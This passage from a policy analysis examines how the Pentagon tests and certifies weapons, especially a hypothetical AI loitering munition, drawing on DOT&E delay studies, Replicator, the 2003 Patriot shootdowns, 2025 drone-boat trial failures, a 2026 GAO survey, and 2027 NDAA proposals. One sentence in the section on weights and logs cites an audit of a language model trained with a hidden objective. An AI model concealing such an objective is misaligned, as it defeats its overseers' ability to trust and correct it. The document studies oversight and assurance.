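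DOT&E had an interest in this result. Inside Defense observed at the time that the review could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The office also chose the categories, and when a radio fails to meet an outdated requirement, it counts a defect in the radio, while the programme manager may blame the requirement or the tester who insisted on it. But Carter, whose job was to get weapons delivered, co-signed the 2011 memo, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that acquisition and test officials could name only a limited number of significant disputes over operational testing. The ranking of the causes is therefore probably right, even if the exact counts are open to argument.

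These studies are only a partial answer to Hegseth. They count the reasons for delays but don't measure their length, so a programme that lost two weeks to a missing target counts the same as one that lost two years. They also cover testing rather than certification as a whole. DOT&E has no category for the legal review, the senior review or the authority to operate, and the Pentagon itself says the last can take months.

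A later draft, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), goes through programmes one by one and includes examples of almost every cause of delay.

| Where the time went | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Rifleman Radio, for foot soldiers: after disappointing tests, officials changed how they would buy it in 2012 and changed the requirements in 2016 |
| Budgets | MEADS, an air-defence system: the three partner countries shifted funding to later years |
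| Contracts | CIRCM, which protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles: a formal protest over the choice of companies added six months |
| Production | Stryker Mobile Gun System: poor quality in newly built vehicles set a test back by a year |
| Conduct of tests | THAAD, a missile-defence system: faulty target missiles prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009 |
| Defects found in tests | Spider, a networked landmine system: soldiers could not operate it |

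THAAD's interceptor was a worse problem than its targets. Its first six attempts to intercept a target in that phase of development all failed, each in a different way, and DOT&E mostly blamed poor quality control and unreliable parts. The programme then stopped flight tests for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. Lighter testing would not have delivered a working interceptor any sooner.

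GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years for the Pentagon's major programmes, and GAO expects it to rise. The department's faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, should take no more than five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and GAO found that some programmes left it without anything units could use. GAO also lists overly prescriptive requirements among the persistent causes of delay.

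Testers could find many defects sooner if programmes involved them earlier. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared the Pentagon's test rules with the practice of leading companies and found that the rules for the Pentagon's main acquisition routes largely omit early involvement of testers and repeated testing.

A six-month test campaign is about 4% of a 12-year programme, so halving it would hardly change when a new fighter arrives. But if a company develops a loitering munition in a year and then tests it for six months, testing takes a third of the total time. The old studies probably understate how much certification could slow cheap autonomous weapons, because most of the programmes they covered were slow for other reasons. Hegseth's supporters have a better argument here than the record of ships and radios suggests.

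### Weapons that troops received early

For most of these programmes, DOT&E measured the delay to the decision on full-rate production, which lets a service buy a weapon in quantity. Troops may have the weapon long before that. The decision on the Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years, but deliveries of the aircraft were unaffected. So a long delay in DOT&E's table doesn't always mean that soldiers fought without the weapon, and D × T in the formula can be much smaller than that delay would imply.

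Early deliveries to units have had mixed results. In 2009 the Army issued 66 Spider systems under an urgent release, although operational testers had judged Spider neither effective nor suitable in a test that March. Earlier developmental tests had focused on the technical requirements rather than whether soldiers could operate the system. Units reported only limited use of the 66 systems. Spider passed in November 2012, after engineers improved the software and the training. The early release had gained little because soldiers couldn't operate the system well enough for it to save many lives.

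The Precision Guidance Kit, a fuze that steers artillery shells by satellite, is a better example for advocates of speed. In tests in 2009 and 2010 it worked 63% of the time, against a planned 87%. Engineers changed the design, and a short round of tests aimed at the known weakness showed that the fuze had become reliable. This was enough evidence for the Army to send about 1,300 fuzes to deployed forces in 2013, two years before the full operational test, which the fuze passed.

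That would be a sensible model for the munition's autopilot or battery, but it works less well for the recogniser. The Army knew what was wrong with the fuze and could measure it, whereas the munition's developers don't know about the track marks.

A service can also buy equipment too early and end up with nothing it can use in operations. According to GAO, the Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on augmented-reality headgear for close combat. The programme has produced thousands of units but has not yet delivered an operational capability.

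### Replicator

In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, launched Replicator, a Pentagon effort to counter China's growing forces with autonomous drones cheap enough to lose. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" by August 2025. According to Inkstick's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, Replicator relied on existing authorities and commercial partnerships to speed up fielding, rather than on a traditional acquisition programme. Asia Times puts its initial funding at $1 billion.

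The exact number delivered is secret. The Washington Times (2025) writes that it was apparently in the hundreds by the deadline, and Responsible Statecraft cites the Congressional Research Service for the same estimate. At a public event, T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator's first phase, likewise described "hundreds of drones" supplied to units and "thousands more on contract" (DefenseScoop, 2025). In June 2025 Hegseth told Congress that the initiative had made "enormous strides". MeriTalk, citing officials familiar with the programme, also presented the result as major progress.

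Drones that are only on contract do not yet protect anyone, so Replicator missed its goal by a wide margin by its own standard. According to The Washington Times, its supporters reply that its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys such systems. That may be true, but such a change is much harder to verify than a number of drones.

Asia Times, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, attributes Replicator's shortfall to delays, rising costs and software trouble. The Pentagon then moved the work to its new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Certification is not among the reasons given, which is some evidence against the view that it is the main obstacle to fielding autonomous weapons. The evidence is not conclusive, because "delays" could include a wait for approvals, and trials may have revealed the software trouble. But Replicator had high-level backing and its own money, and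 it still could not get several thousand working drones built and delivered in two years.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies each object on the radar by how it flies, and can engage automatically or leave the decision to the crew. In 2002 a new version failed to meet all its key performance thresholds in an operational test. The Pentagon deferred full-rate production, but the Army kept buying missiles in two-year batches and took Patriot to war in Iraq the following spring. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, records that it performed well there against simple Iraqi ballistic missiles, as expected from the test. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

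On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado did not answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in what they believed was self-defence. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

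Part of the problem was already known. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. More testing of that equipment would only have confirmed the fault.

Testers could have done more to find the misclassification without measuring how often it happened. They could have flown a friendly jet down towards a battery with the jet's transponder off and watched what appeared on the screen. Measuring the rate would have taken far more flights. By the board's count, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. If each sortie was one chance for a mistake, two losses are a rate of about 1 in 20,000. By the formula for clean flights, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a misclassification to show that the rate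 was lower than that.

Programmers had written Patriot's classification rules, so anyone with access could read them, which nobody can do with a neural network, but the airmen still died. An engineer might well have noticed that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles overlapped with the path of a jet coming in to land, but only if she had thought to compare the two. Readable internals help people who already suspect the right problem, and neural networks seem unlikely to be any easier in this respect.

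Better training might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry criticised the Army for teaching crews to recognise generic threats and trust the system rather than to spot false alarms. A crew who knew how unlikely an anti-radiation missile was in that war might have held fire. But they had only a minute to decide, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

The Army may still have been right to deploy Patriot. Without it, Iraqi missiles could have hit crowded bases in Kuwait, and it may well have saved more people than the three it killed. The stronger criticism is that the Army fielded it without enough protection against a known weakness. Officials could have approved it only for use against ballistic missiles, which might have saved the Tornado's crew. That limit would not have saved the Navy pilot, because in his case the software falsely reported a ballistic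 missile. Restricting the approved targets does not help when the classifier misidentifies a target, as also happened with the munition over the building site.

The Army has since modified the software and run operational tests on each major version. By DOT&E's count, the decision on full-rate production was still at least 17 years late in 2018, but Patriot had been in service throughout the delay.

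### Boats and drones in 2025

The reported failures of 2025 happened in trials and killed no one. Reuters reported in August that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat, built by a rival company, ran into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The two companies were Saronic and BlackSea. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Rescuers got him out unhurt. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. Both boatbuilders declined to comment. L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software to the programme, said it stood behind the safety of its product.

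In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Navy exercise in May in which more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software rejected their commands and stopped. Stopping was their fail-safe, but a motionless boat endangers other vessels, and sailors warned that someone could have died. The newspaper also reported that an Anduril interceptor drone had started a fire of about 22 acres during a test in Oregon. Anduril replied that it fails often and on purpose because it would rather find faults in trials than leave soldiers to find them in war.

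The reply is fair, and advocates of more testing should accept it. A company that never fails in trials is probably not trying hard enough. But the reply is a weaker defence of the incident that left the captain in the water, because a trial meant to expose faults should not put people next to a boat that may accelerate without warning.

Inspecting a neural network would probably have prevented none of the boat accidents. As far as the reports show, they came from badly connected software and human error, not from anything a network had learned. Engineers could probably have found some of the communication faults ashore by connecting the two suppliers' systems and running them together for a few days. A rule to cut the engine before attaching the line might have prevented the accident under tow. The accidents therefore support more thorough testing and better procedures, but they give almost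 no support for inspecting a network's internals.

The track-mark fault is harder to notice than a boat climbing over another boat, because a unit can easily record a dive on an excavator as a hit. The public record consists mainly of failures that somebody could see, so it is weak evidence that learned components rarely fail this way.

### Fewer testers

In late May 2025, during these trials, Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The loss of contractors presumably explains why Schmidt and Guertin put the loss of resources at 80% although the staff shrank by only half. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called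 the decision reckless.

Cutting DOT&E doesn't address the causes of delay that the office and Carter's team identified. Tests ran late mostly for lack of ships, targets and ranges, and a smaller office doesn't provide any of these. DOT&E must still approve test plans for the programmes it oversees, so with half the people it could cause delays itself. The office may well have duplicated some of the services' work, and $300 million would pay for many test flights if the Pentagon spent it on them.

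The cut mainly affects independent scrutiny. The services still test their own weapons, but fewer outsiders are left to question gaps in the testing, such as the failure to fly the munition over asphalt. GAO wants testers involved from the start of a programme, which takes more of their time. Its annual assessment reports that most of the programmes it reviewed had trouble with their acquisition workforce and that most were not replacing staff who left.

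### The GAO survey of October 2026

The survey of ten military AI projects was part of *Artificial Intelligence*, a wider GAO review published on 14 October 2026. The review examined the department's approach to "Responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. For the survey, the auditors asked ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

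Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ. This could be a good sign, since it means those teams looked for risks. The other four teams may have had safer projects or may not have looked for risks.

Four officials answered that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a stricter version of that answer, reporting that no requirements matched the tenets. If so, the four projects ignored the tenets altogether rather than departing from them in places. In either case, most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets.

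The survey is weak evidence of how common such gaps are. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Even if GAO had drawn its ten cases at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. For the three officials who didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, the range is 7% to 65%. GAO selected the cases, and some were at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not exist yet. Officials were also describing their own projects and may have been reluctant to tell an auditor that a project ignored the rules, so the real gaps could be larger than their answers suggest.

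The survey covers only ten projects, but its four counterexamples are enough to refute any claim that the Pentagon builds its tenets into every AI project. The survey can't show that the gaps in those four projects have caused any harm, or that the projects work less well than the other six.

The word "aligned" is also ambiguous. According to GAO, Hegseth's January strategy clarified that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, while the 2021 tenets are about oversight, verification and monitoring. An official who answered after January could have meant either.

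GAO found that in February 2026 the division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts, and officials expected to leave the others vacant during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that by April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. A working council meant to help project teams did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that joint work could have eased problems they had during the gap. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing. By 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR, though only eight days had passed.

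ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO regards responsible practices as a way to adopt AI faster. GAO could be right, since teams also lose time when they can't get a clear answer about the rules, but it gives no measurement of the time saved.

For the munition, the uncertainty about monitoring matters most, because an army that fields it early relies on people to notice its mistakes in use and correct them within weeks. To do that, someone has to review the recordings and count the excavators it mistook for targets.

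## How acquisition could serve both aims

An army can field a weapon early and gather the missing evidence later, but only if its rules require someone to gather it and to restrict the weapon if the results are bad. Hegseth has begun to rewrite approval rules for counter-drone weapons, such as jammers and interceptors that protect bases from small drones. These weapons are simpler than a munition that searches for tanks, but his changes help show which parts of an approval officials can shorten without losing evidence.

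### The counter-drone memorandum

According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum of 28 September 2026 changes how officials handle requests for these weapons, but not when troops may use them. Every approval hurdle gets a named owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's defence against small drones. If an approver hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office.

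Requiring officials to defend refusals in writing should counter the tendency to blame them for accidents and not for delay, but it may overcorrect. An official with doubts could find it easier to approve a weapon than to justify a refusal to a task force that wants the weapon in use. Hegseth could reduce that pressure by requiring a signed explanation for approvals too.

Under the directive, approvers are also to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests point to a low or manageable risk, so that troops can use the weapon while officials finish the longer-term paperwork. If another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use or test result, approvers must use its documents. Services may not repeat a safety review without a material change. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone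 pursuits*, reports that the task force will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. According to a footnote, it removes references to a Deputy General Counsel for programmes under the new unmanned systems portfolio office. In the first version, this lawyer coordinated legal support and helped with a "fielding review". Vincent reports that services now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, and that the sentence about the fielding review is gone. It is unclear whether the review was dropped or only the lawyer's part in it. The corrected copy also tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon did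 not immediately explain the changes.

### Which provisions would suit a weapon that chooses its targets

A mistake by a jammer usually brings down someone's drone, but a loitering munition may kill civilians. Some of the provisions would still suit the munition. Named owners, deadlines and escalation shorten the time a file waits without reducing the evidence. The 30-day rule is safe because if nobody replies in time, the result is a complaint rather than automatic approval.

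Counting delay as a risk also makes sense for the munition, as long as officials estimate the rest of the formula too. An approver could write down a rough figure for each term, and a later reviewer could compare the figures with what happened.

The ban on repeated safety reviews would need a stricter definition of a material change, because nobody can tell from a description of an update whether the recogniser now mistakes combine harvesters for tanks. Officials could treat every retraining as material until a comparison with the approved version shows otherwise. That comparison takes hours, so the stricter rule would barely delay the munition.

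With updates every 14 days, each version would be usable for only four days if lawyers reviewed it separately and took the full 10 days allowed. Their review would therefore have to cover a range of updates in advance.

Interim approvals are the most useful provision for the munition and probably the most dangerous. They depend on tests that "point to" a low risk, and the track-mark recogniser would easily pass such tests on soft ground. An interim approval should therefore specify the ground, weather and targets covered by the tests.

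### Evidence from the first prototype

Schmidt and Guertin propose counting developmental flights towards the operational evaluation, which could start with the first prototype. Before it flies, testers and the manufacturer would agree on what to record on each flight, such as the software version, the terrain, the weather and every object that scored above the threshold. The Air Force has tried something similar with the YFQ-44A.

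The main danger is that a company will show officials only its best test results. If a munition attacks something it shouldn't on 5% of its flights, it has about a 36% chance of completing a series of 20 flights without a mistake. A company that flies five such series has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean series to show officials. Officials can prevent this by counting every flight the company registered before take-off, and no others. Early flights are also weak evidence about later versions of the recogniser, unless testers have good grounds for combining results across versions.

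Some systems need more proof than others. Civil aviation already grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Under the standard DO-178C, developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could bring down the aircraft, 26 if the effect would be minor, and none if it would have no effect on safety.

Project teams have an incentive to rate their own systems as harmless, so someone else should do the rating. The rating should also account for how many copies the army will use, because an official who looks at one cheap munition at a time could easily class it as a minor risk.

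### Approvals that expire, and approvals that travel

If an approval expires, someone has to review the evidence again. The Pentagon's authorities to operate have traditionally lasted up to three years, and since 2022 some software teams have been able to get a continuous version in return for constant monitoring. Three years would be far too long for the munition. If the enemy takes about six weeks to counter a new weapon, an approval based on data older than that may not account for the enemy's current methods.

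Renewals can turn into a formality, especially if nobody has collected new data. An approval can also expire in the middle of a battle, and commanders will then either ignore the date or lose a weapon they need. It would be better for expiry to restrict how the weapon is used than to ban it outright. A unit that could previously let the munition choose its own targets might have to confirm each one until officials have reviewed the latest recordings.

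Sharing test results between services saves time when both use the same system in the same way. If the Marines have flown the munition 299 times over farmland, the Army gains little from repeating those flights. Engineers can check that the recogniser is identical by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. But the Army would learn almost nothing from tests over the sea about how the recogniser handles excavators, and a mistake in shared tests would affect every service that relies on them. If the Army has to accept the Marines' results, it should spend some of the time it saves on flights over different terrain.

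### Agreeing on changes in advance

American medical-device regulators have faced much the same problem with software that learns. A company might sell a program that finds tumours in scans and want to retrain it every few months. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The regulator's guidance of December 2024 asks for three things:

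- a description of the changes the company intends to make;
- the method it will use to develop and test them, including the results they must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The company can then make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

A plan for the munition could allow retraining on new pictures of vehicles it already attacks, such as tanks under nets. The manufacturer would have to run every stored test and show that the new version's decisions differ from the old one's on fewer than 1 in 1,000 recorded flights without netted tanks. New types of target, new terrain and changes to the attack threshold would need fresh approval.

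Small permitted changes can add up. If each of 26 updates in a year changes the decision on 1 flight in 1,000, the munition may end the year deciding differently from the approved version on 2.6% of flights. A failure rate of 1% could have grown to 3.6% without any update breaking the rule. The manufacturer should therefore compare each version with both the previous one and the one officials approved. The medical analogy also has limits, because an enemy can disguise its targets in response to new software, while tumours don't change their appearance in response to a hospital's software. A plan can cover the nets the enemy already uses, but not a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

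### Weights, training data and logs

Inspectors can do little without the network itself. In the audit of a language model with a hidden objective, the only team that failed to find the objective was the one without access to the model's weights or training data. The best time for the government to ask for the weights and training data is before it signs the contract, while the manufacturer is still trying to win it.

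*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House and Senate versions of the annual defence policy bill both make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights let the government use a company's technical data and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial purposes. The Senate version is narrower and doesn't address how the rights extend to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. That omission matters for the munition because a subcontractor labelled its 50,000 training photographs. Technical data also may not include photographs or network weights, so a contract should name both.

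Some companies will refuse to give the government access to their models' weights, or will charge much more for it. The weights are their most valuable property, and an enemy who stole them could use his own computers to search for disguises that fool the system. As a compromise, inspectors could work on the manufacturer's premises and take away only their findings. Access is also useless unless the government has people who can use it, and after the cuts to the testing office there is a real possibility that it won't.

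Logs pose a more practical difficulty because the munition destroys its memory when it attacks. It would have to transmit its last pictures and scores before impact, but the enemy will often be jamming the link. The contract could require a short burst of data before the dive and a full record from every munition that returns without attacking. Jamming would still leave investigators with no record of some attacks.

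### One argument for all the approvals

A munition that needs separate approvals for safety, cyber security, performance and law can pass them all and still have a fault that no office was responsible for finding. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that an enemy can mislead with doctored pictures. The security team looks for ordinary software vulnerabilities and the safety board checks the machinery, but neither checks whether a strange pattern in front of the camera can make the robot move dangerously. Separate approvals also waste time, since each office may want its own tests or a slightly different report.

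Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose a single assurance case instead. Its main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve what it is for without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. They describe three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Developers describe the mission, the system and its AI components. They break the main claim into smaller ones, and agree with the people who will accept the case on what evidence each claim needs.
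2. **Establish.** Testers assess the system, developers fix what they find, and testers check the fixes. This repeats until the responsible officials accept the main claim.
3. **Maintain.** The users' organisation watches for changes in the system and its surroundings, controls which version is in use, and reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk appears.

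For the munition, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It stays inside the box | Verified monitor, flights towards the edge |
| On soft farmland it attacks something it shouldn't on fewer than 1 flight in 100 | 299 clean flights |
| It doesn't depend on track marks to find tanks | Edited pictures, inspection of the network |
| Operators can stop it in time | Trials with tired crews |

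This makes it easier to see what a change affects. A heavier warhead means the claim about the box has to be checked again, but it doesn't affect the claim about track marks. If the claim about track marks turns out to be false, the 299 flights still count as evidence, but only for soft ground.

Kapusta and colleagues expect the framework to save time mainly because developers will know what officials want. They set no acceptable level of risk and prescribe no test methods. They regard explainability as one way to control some risks but don't require it. They acknowledge that the steps need more detail before programmes can use them, and they report no trial on a real weapon.

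Assurance cases have failed before. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. The munition's manufacturer would also be tempted to collect only evidence that supports its claims. One remedy is to pay a second team to look for flaws in its case.

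In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules for military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which cover a system from planning to use. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval. The rules put into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One requires relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and developers to design systems that make this possible. Part 1 of a JSP binds the ministry, whereas the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI are only a memo. But JSP 936 leaves "appropriately" to judgement, as the American directive does, so a British official could also approve the track-mark recogniser without anyone having looked inside it.

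### Legal reviews near the front

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, starts with a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Engineers may have to update the weapons within hours. Under current Army rules, if soldiers' modifications substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the earlier legal opinion lapses and a central office has to write a new one. McKee and Colclough doubt that one office can keep up.

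McKee and Colclough suggest three reforms. Lawyers in fighting units could write preliminary reviews, with more authority delegated to lower levels during combat. Headquarters could approve a basic system once and let commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war approve modifications. Or the central office could set up a fast-track board that uses AI to sort urgent cases from routine ones. They also want the Army to define when retraining requires a new review.

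Lawyers who review updates faster still need evidence of what the weapon has learned. Suppose engineers retrain the munition on pictures of tanks covered in tyres, and it recognises those tanks again. It may also have learned to classify a pile of tyres as a tank, and could attack a lorry delivering tyres to a garage. Lawyers have to ask whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and a unit's lawyer can't answer that from a description of the update. She may also feel pressure to approve it, because she works for a commander who wants the weapon that night.

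Delegating modifications to the theatre seems the most promising of the three, especially together with a change plan. Lawyers at headquarters would approve the munition and the plan in advance. The theatre's lawyer would only have to check that the update falls within the plan and that the munition did not identify any of 500 pictures of tyre lorries and garages as targets. She could do that in an evening if someone had collected the pictures beforehand.

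### A requirement on internal behaviour that testers could check

A rule on steerability in the new Directive 3000.09 would have to be one that a manufacturer can meet and an official can verify. A demand to "understand the network" would fail, because nobody could say when the manufacturer had met it. A narrower rule might work. The following draft is an illustration, and its thresholds are invented:

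1. Inspectors keep a list of things that must not decide an attack, such as track marks, shadows and piles of tyres. They add to it whenever a test or an accident suggests a new one.
2. For each item, inspectors remove it from 500 pictures of tanks. The recogniser may lose no more than 2 detections in 100.
3. Inspectors put the same item into 500 pictures without a military vehicle. The recogniser may not classify any of them as a target.
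4. Inspectors look for the item inside the network with a probe and remove what they find. If this costs more than 5 detections in 100 beyond the loss from removing random directions, the manufacturer must explain why or retrain the recogniser.
5. If the recogniser fails any check, officials may still approve it for conditions in which the failure doesn't matter, and must write those conditions into the approval.
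6. Inspectors state which items they didn't check.

If the recogniser passes the third check, its error rate on such pictures is below about 0.6%, according to the formula for clean flights. The second and third checks test behaviour and would probably find most of the faults. The fourth helps where editing leaves traces that confuse the recogniser, or where inspectors can't remove an item cleanly. A good result on the fourth check is weak evidence, because the network may store the information in a way that the probe misses.

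A manufacturer could also train its recogniser on the inspectors' pictures, so inspectors would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly. The rule does nothing about the white ring until somebody thinks to list it. It would still have caught the track marks if anyone had listed them, and would have taken about two weeks for the first version and hours for later ones.

### The munition in four stages

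The table illustrates how these mechanisms could fit together. It does not describe any existing process, and the numbers would differ for another weapon.

| Stage | Evidence before it starts | Limits | Expires after | What reopens the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow flights | Verified monitor, safety review | No warhead | 8 weeks | It leaves the box once |
| Operator selects each target | 59 clean flights, legal review, first check for listed items | Farmland in daylight, 50 munitions | 6 weeks or 100 launches | Operators reject 4 of its suggestions in 100 launches |
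| Munition selects targets | 299 clean flights, the draft rule above, senior review | Soft farmland with no known civilians, 500 munitions | 3 months | A new disguise, or an update outside the change plan |
| Wider use | 299 clean flights on each new kind of ground | Only the kinds of ground tested | 6 months | Any attack on a civilian object |

People check the recordings from the shadow flights against what was there, and these flights count towards the totals of 59 and 299. At 20 flights a week, soldiers get the munition after about three weeks, and it is allowed to select its own targets after about 15 weeks. This assumes testers can justify pooling results from different versions of the recogniser. If they can't, the service has to freeze the recogniser or fly many more flights each week.

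In the earlier example, the 15-week wait for the munition led to about 35 deaths that it could have prevented. Suppose the version with an operator saves lives at half the rate, because the enemy often jams its radio link. Soldiers have it for 12 of the 15 weeks, so it prevents about 14 of those deaths. The other 21 still occur during the wait to find out whether the munition can be trusted on its own.

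Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no autonomous mode, so the manufacturer would have to leave that mode out of the software for the second stage. Otherwise, senior officials would have to approve the weapon before any soldier could use it.

The track marks could be discovered at several points. Inspectors might have listed them. If not, a shadow flight over a building site would record an excavator as a target. If no shadow flight passed over a building site, an operator in the second stage would see the excavator on his screen and reject it. With a true error rate of 1 in 100, operators have about a 2% chance of rejecting four or more suggestions in 100 launches, so the trigger seldom raises a false alarm. If the rate rises to 10 in 100, the chance is about 99%, so the trigger rarely misses a large problem.

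That calculation assumes that operators notice every mistake. Tired operators may accept whatever the munition suggests, and then the trigger never fires. The unit could mix in old recordings of excavators to test whether operators reject them. White rings are harder to catch, because a munition that ignores a tank gives the operator nothing to reject. Someone would have to notice the missed tank through another drone's camera.

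Commanders will also press to move to the next stage early, and officials may start to treat the planned dates as promises. The scheme requires more decisions than a single approval would, and someone has to watch recordings every week. An army that adopted only the early fielding dates and cut its testing staff would take on the risks of the scheme without gathering the evidence.

### What Congress proposed for 2027

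Congress could make some of these mechanisms law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, Defense One (2026) reports. It largely accepts autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of AI, but it would also put rules into statute that are now only policy. According to Arms Control Today, these would:

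- make the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement, with criteria for testing;
- require that people can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target;
- set up a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The Barrier Removal Board could not waive these rules. The failure records would help most by showing how often learned components fail without an obvious sign, which nobody can learn today. The rule on logic is ambiguous, because a log that states "tank, score 0.97" might satisfy it without showing whether the recogniser had responded to a turret or a track mark. Manual control would also be hard to provide for a munition that has lost its radio link.

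Other sections of the bill, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), concern evidence more directly. They cover an alternative test pathway for some programmes, harmonising security boundaries so that offices can accept each other's approvals, and a "functional bill of materials" for AI. A list of components would help inspectors, but they would still need the components themselves.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A committee draft proposes regional test hubs and a central register of test facilities, including those of universities and companies. This would address a documented cause of late tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that a House amendment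 would extend Pentagon policy to AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force.

The Senate bill's most contentious provision for testing would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star general. Senate staff told reporters that the command would have special test and evaluation authorities and limited authority to buy drones on the open market (DefenseScoop, *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026). One staff member explained that Replicator had bought drones without a coherent way to get them to the forces that needed them.

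The new command's testing powers appear to include operational testing, which would make its assessments less independent. The services also test their own weapons, but their test organisations don't answer to the officials who buy the weapons. A new command with orders to move fast might not keep testing separate from buying. It could still learn faster than the services, since the same people would see both the test results and the reports from the front.

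The bill also makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which would provide an outside check on the command. However, Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could protect some of the office's independence at little cost by requiring the command to send it all raw test data, including data from failed flights, and by letting it choose some of the tests.

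The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In late November the leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a common text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Senator Tim Kaine expected it to be settled together with defence spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). But the two chambers had not agreed on spending totals, and temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Support for the new command looked doubtful.

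Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's prospects as uncertain. Congress has a long record of eventually passing the annual bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee counts this one as the 66th. The rules on autonomous weapons may have a better chance than the command because they largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. If negotiators drop the rules now, the next Congress could take them up again, but until then the Pentagon can change or waive its own policy.
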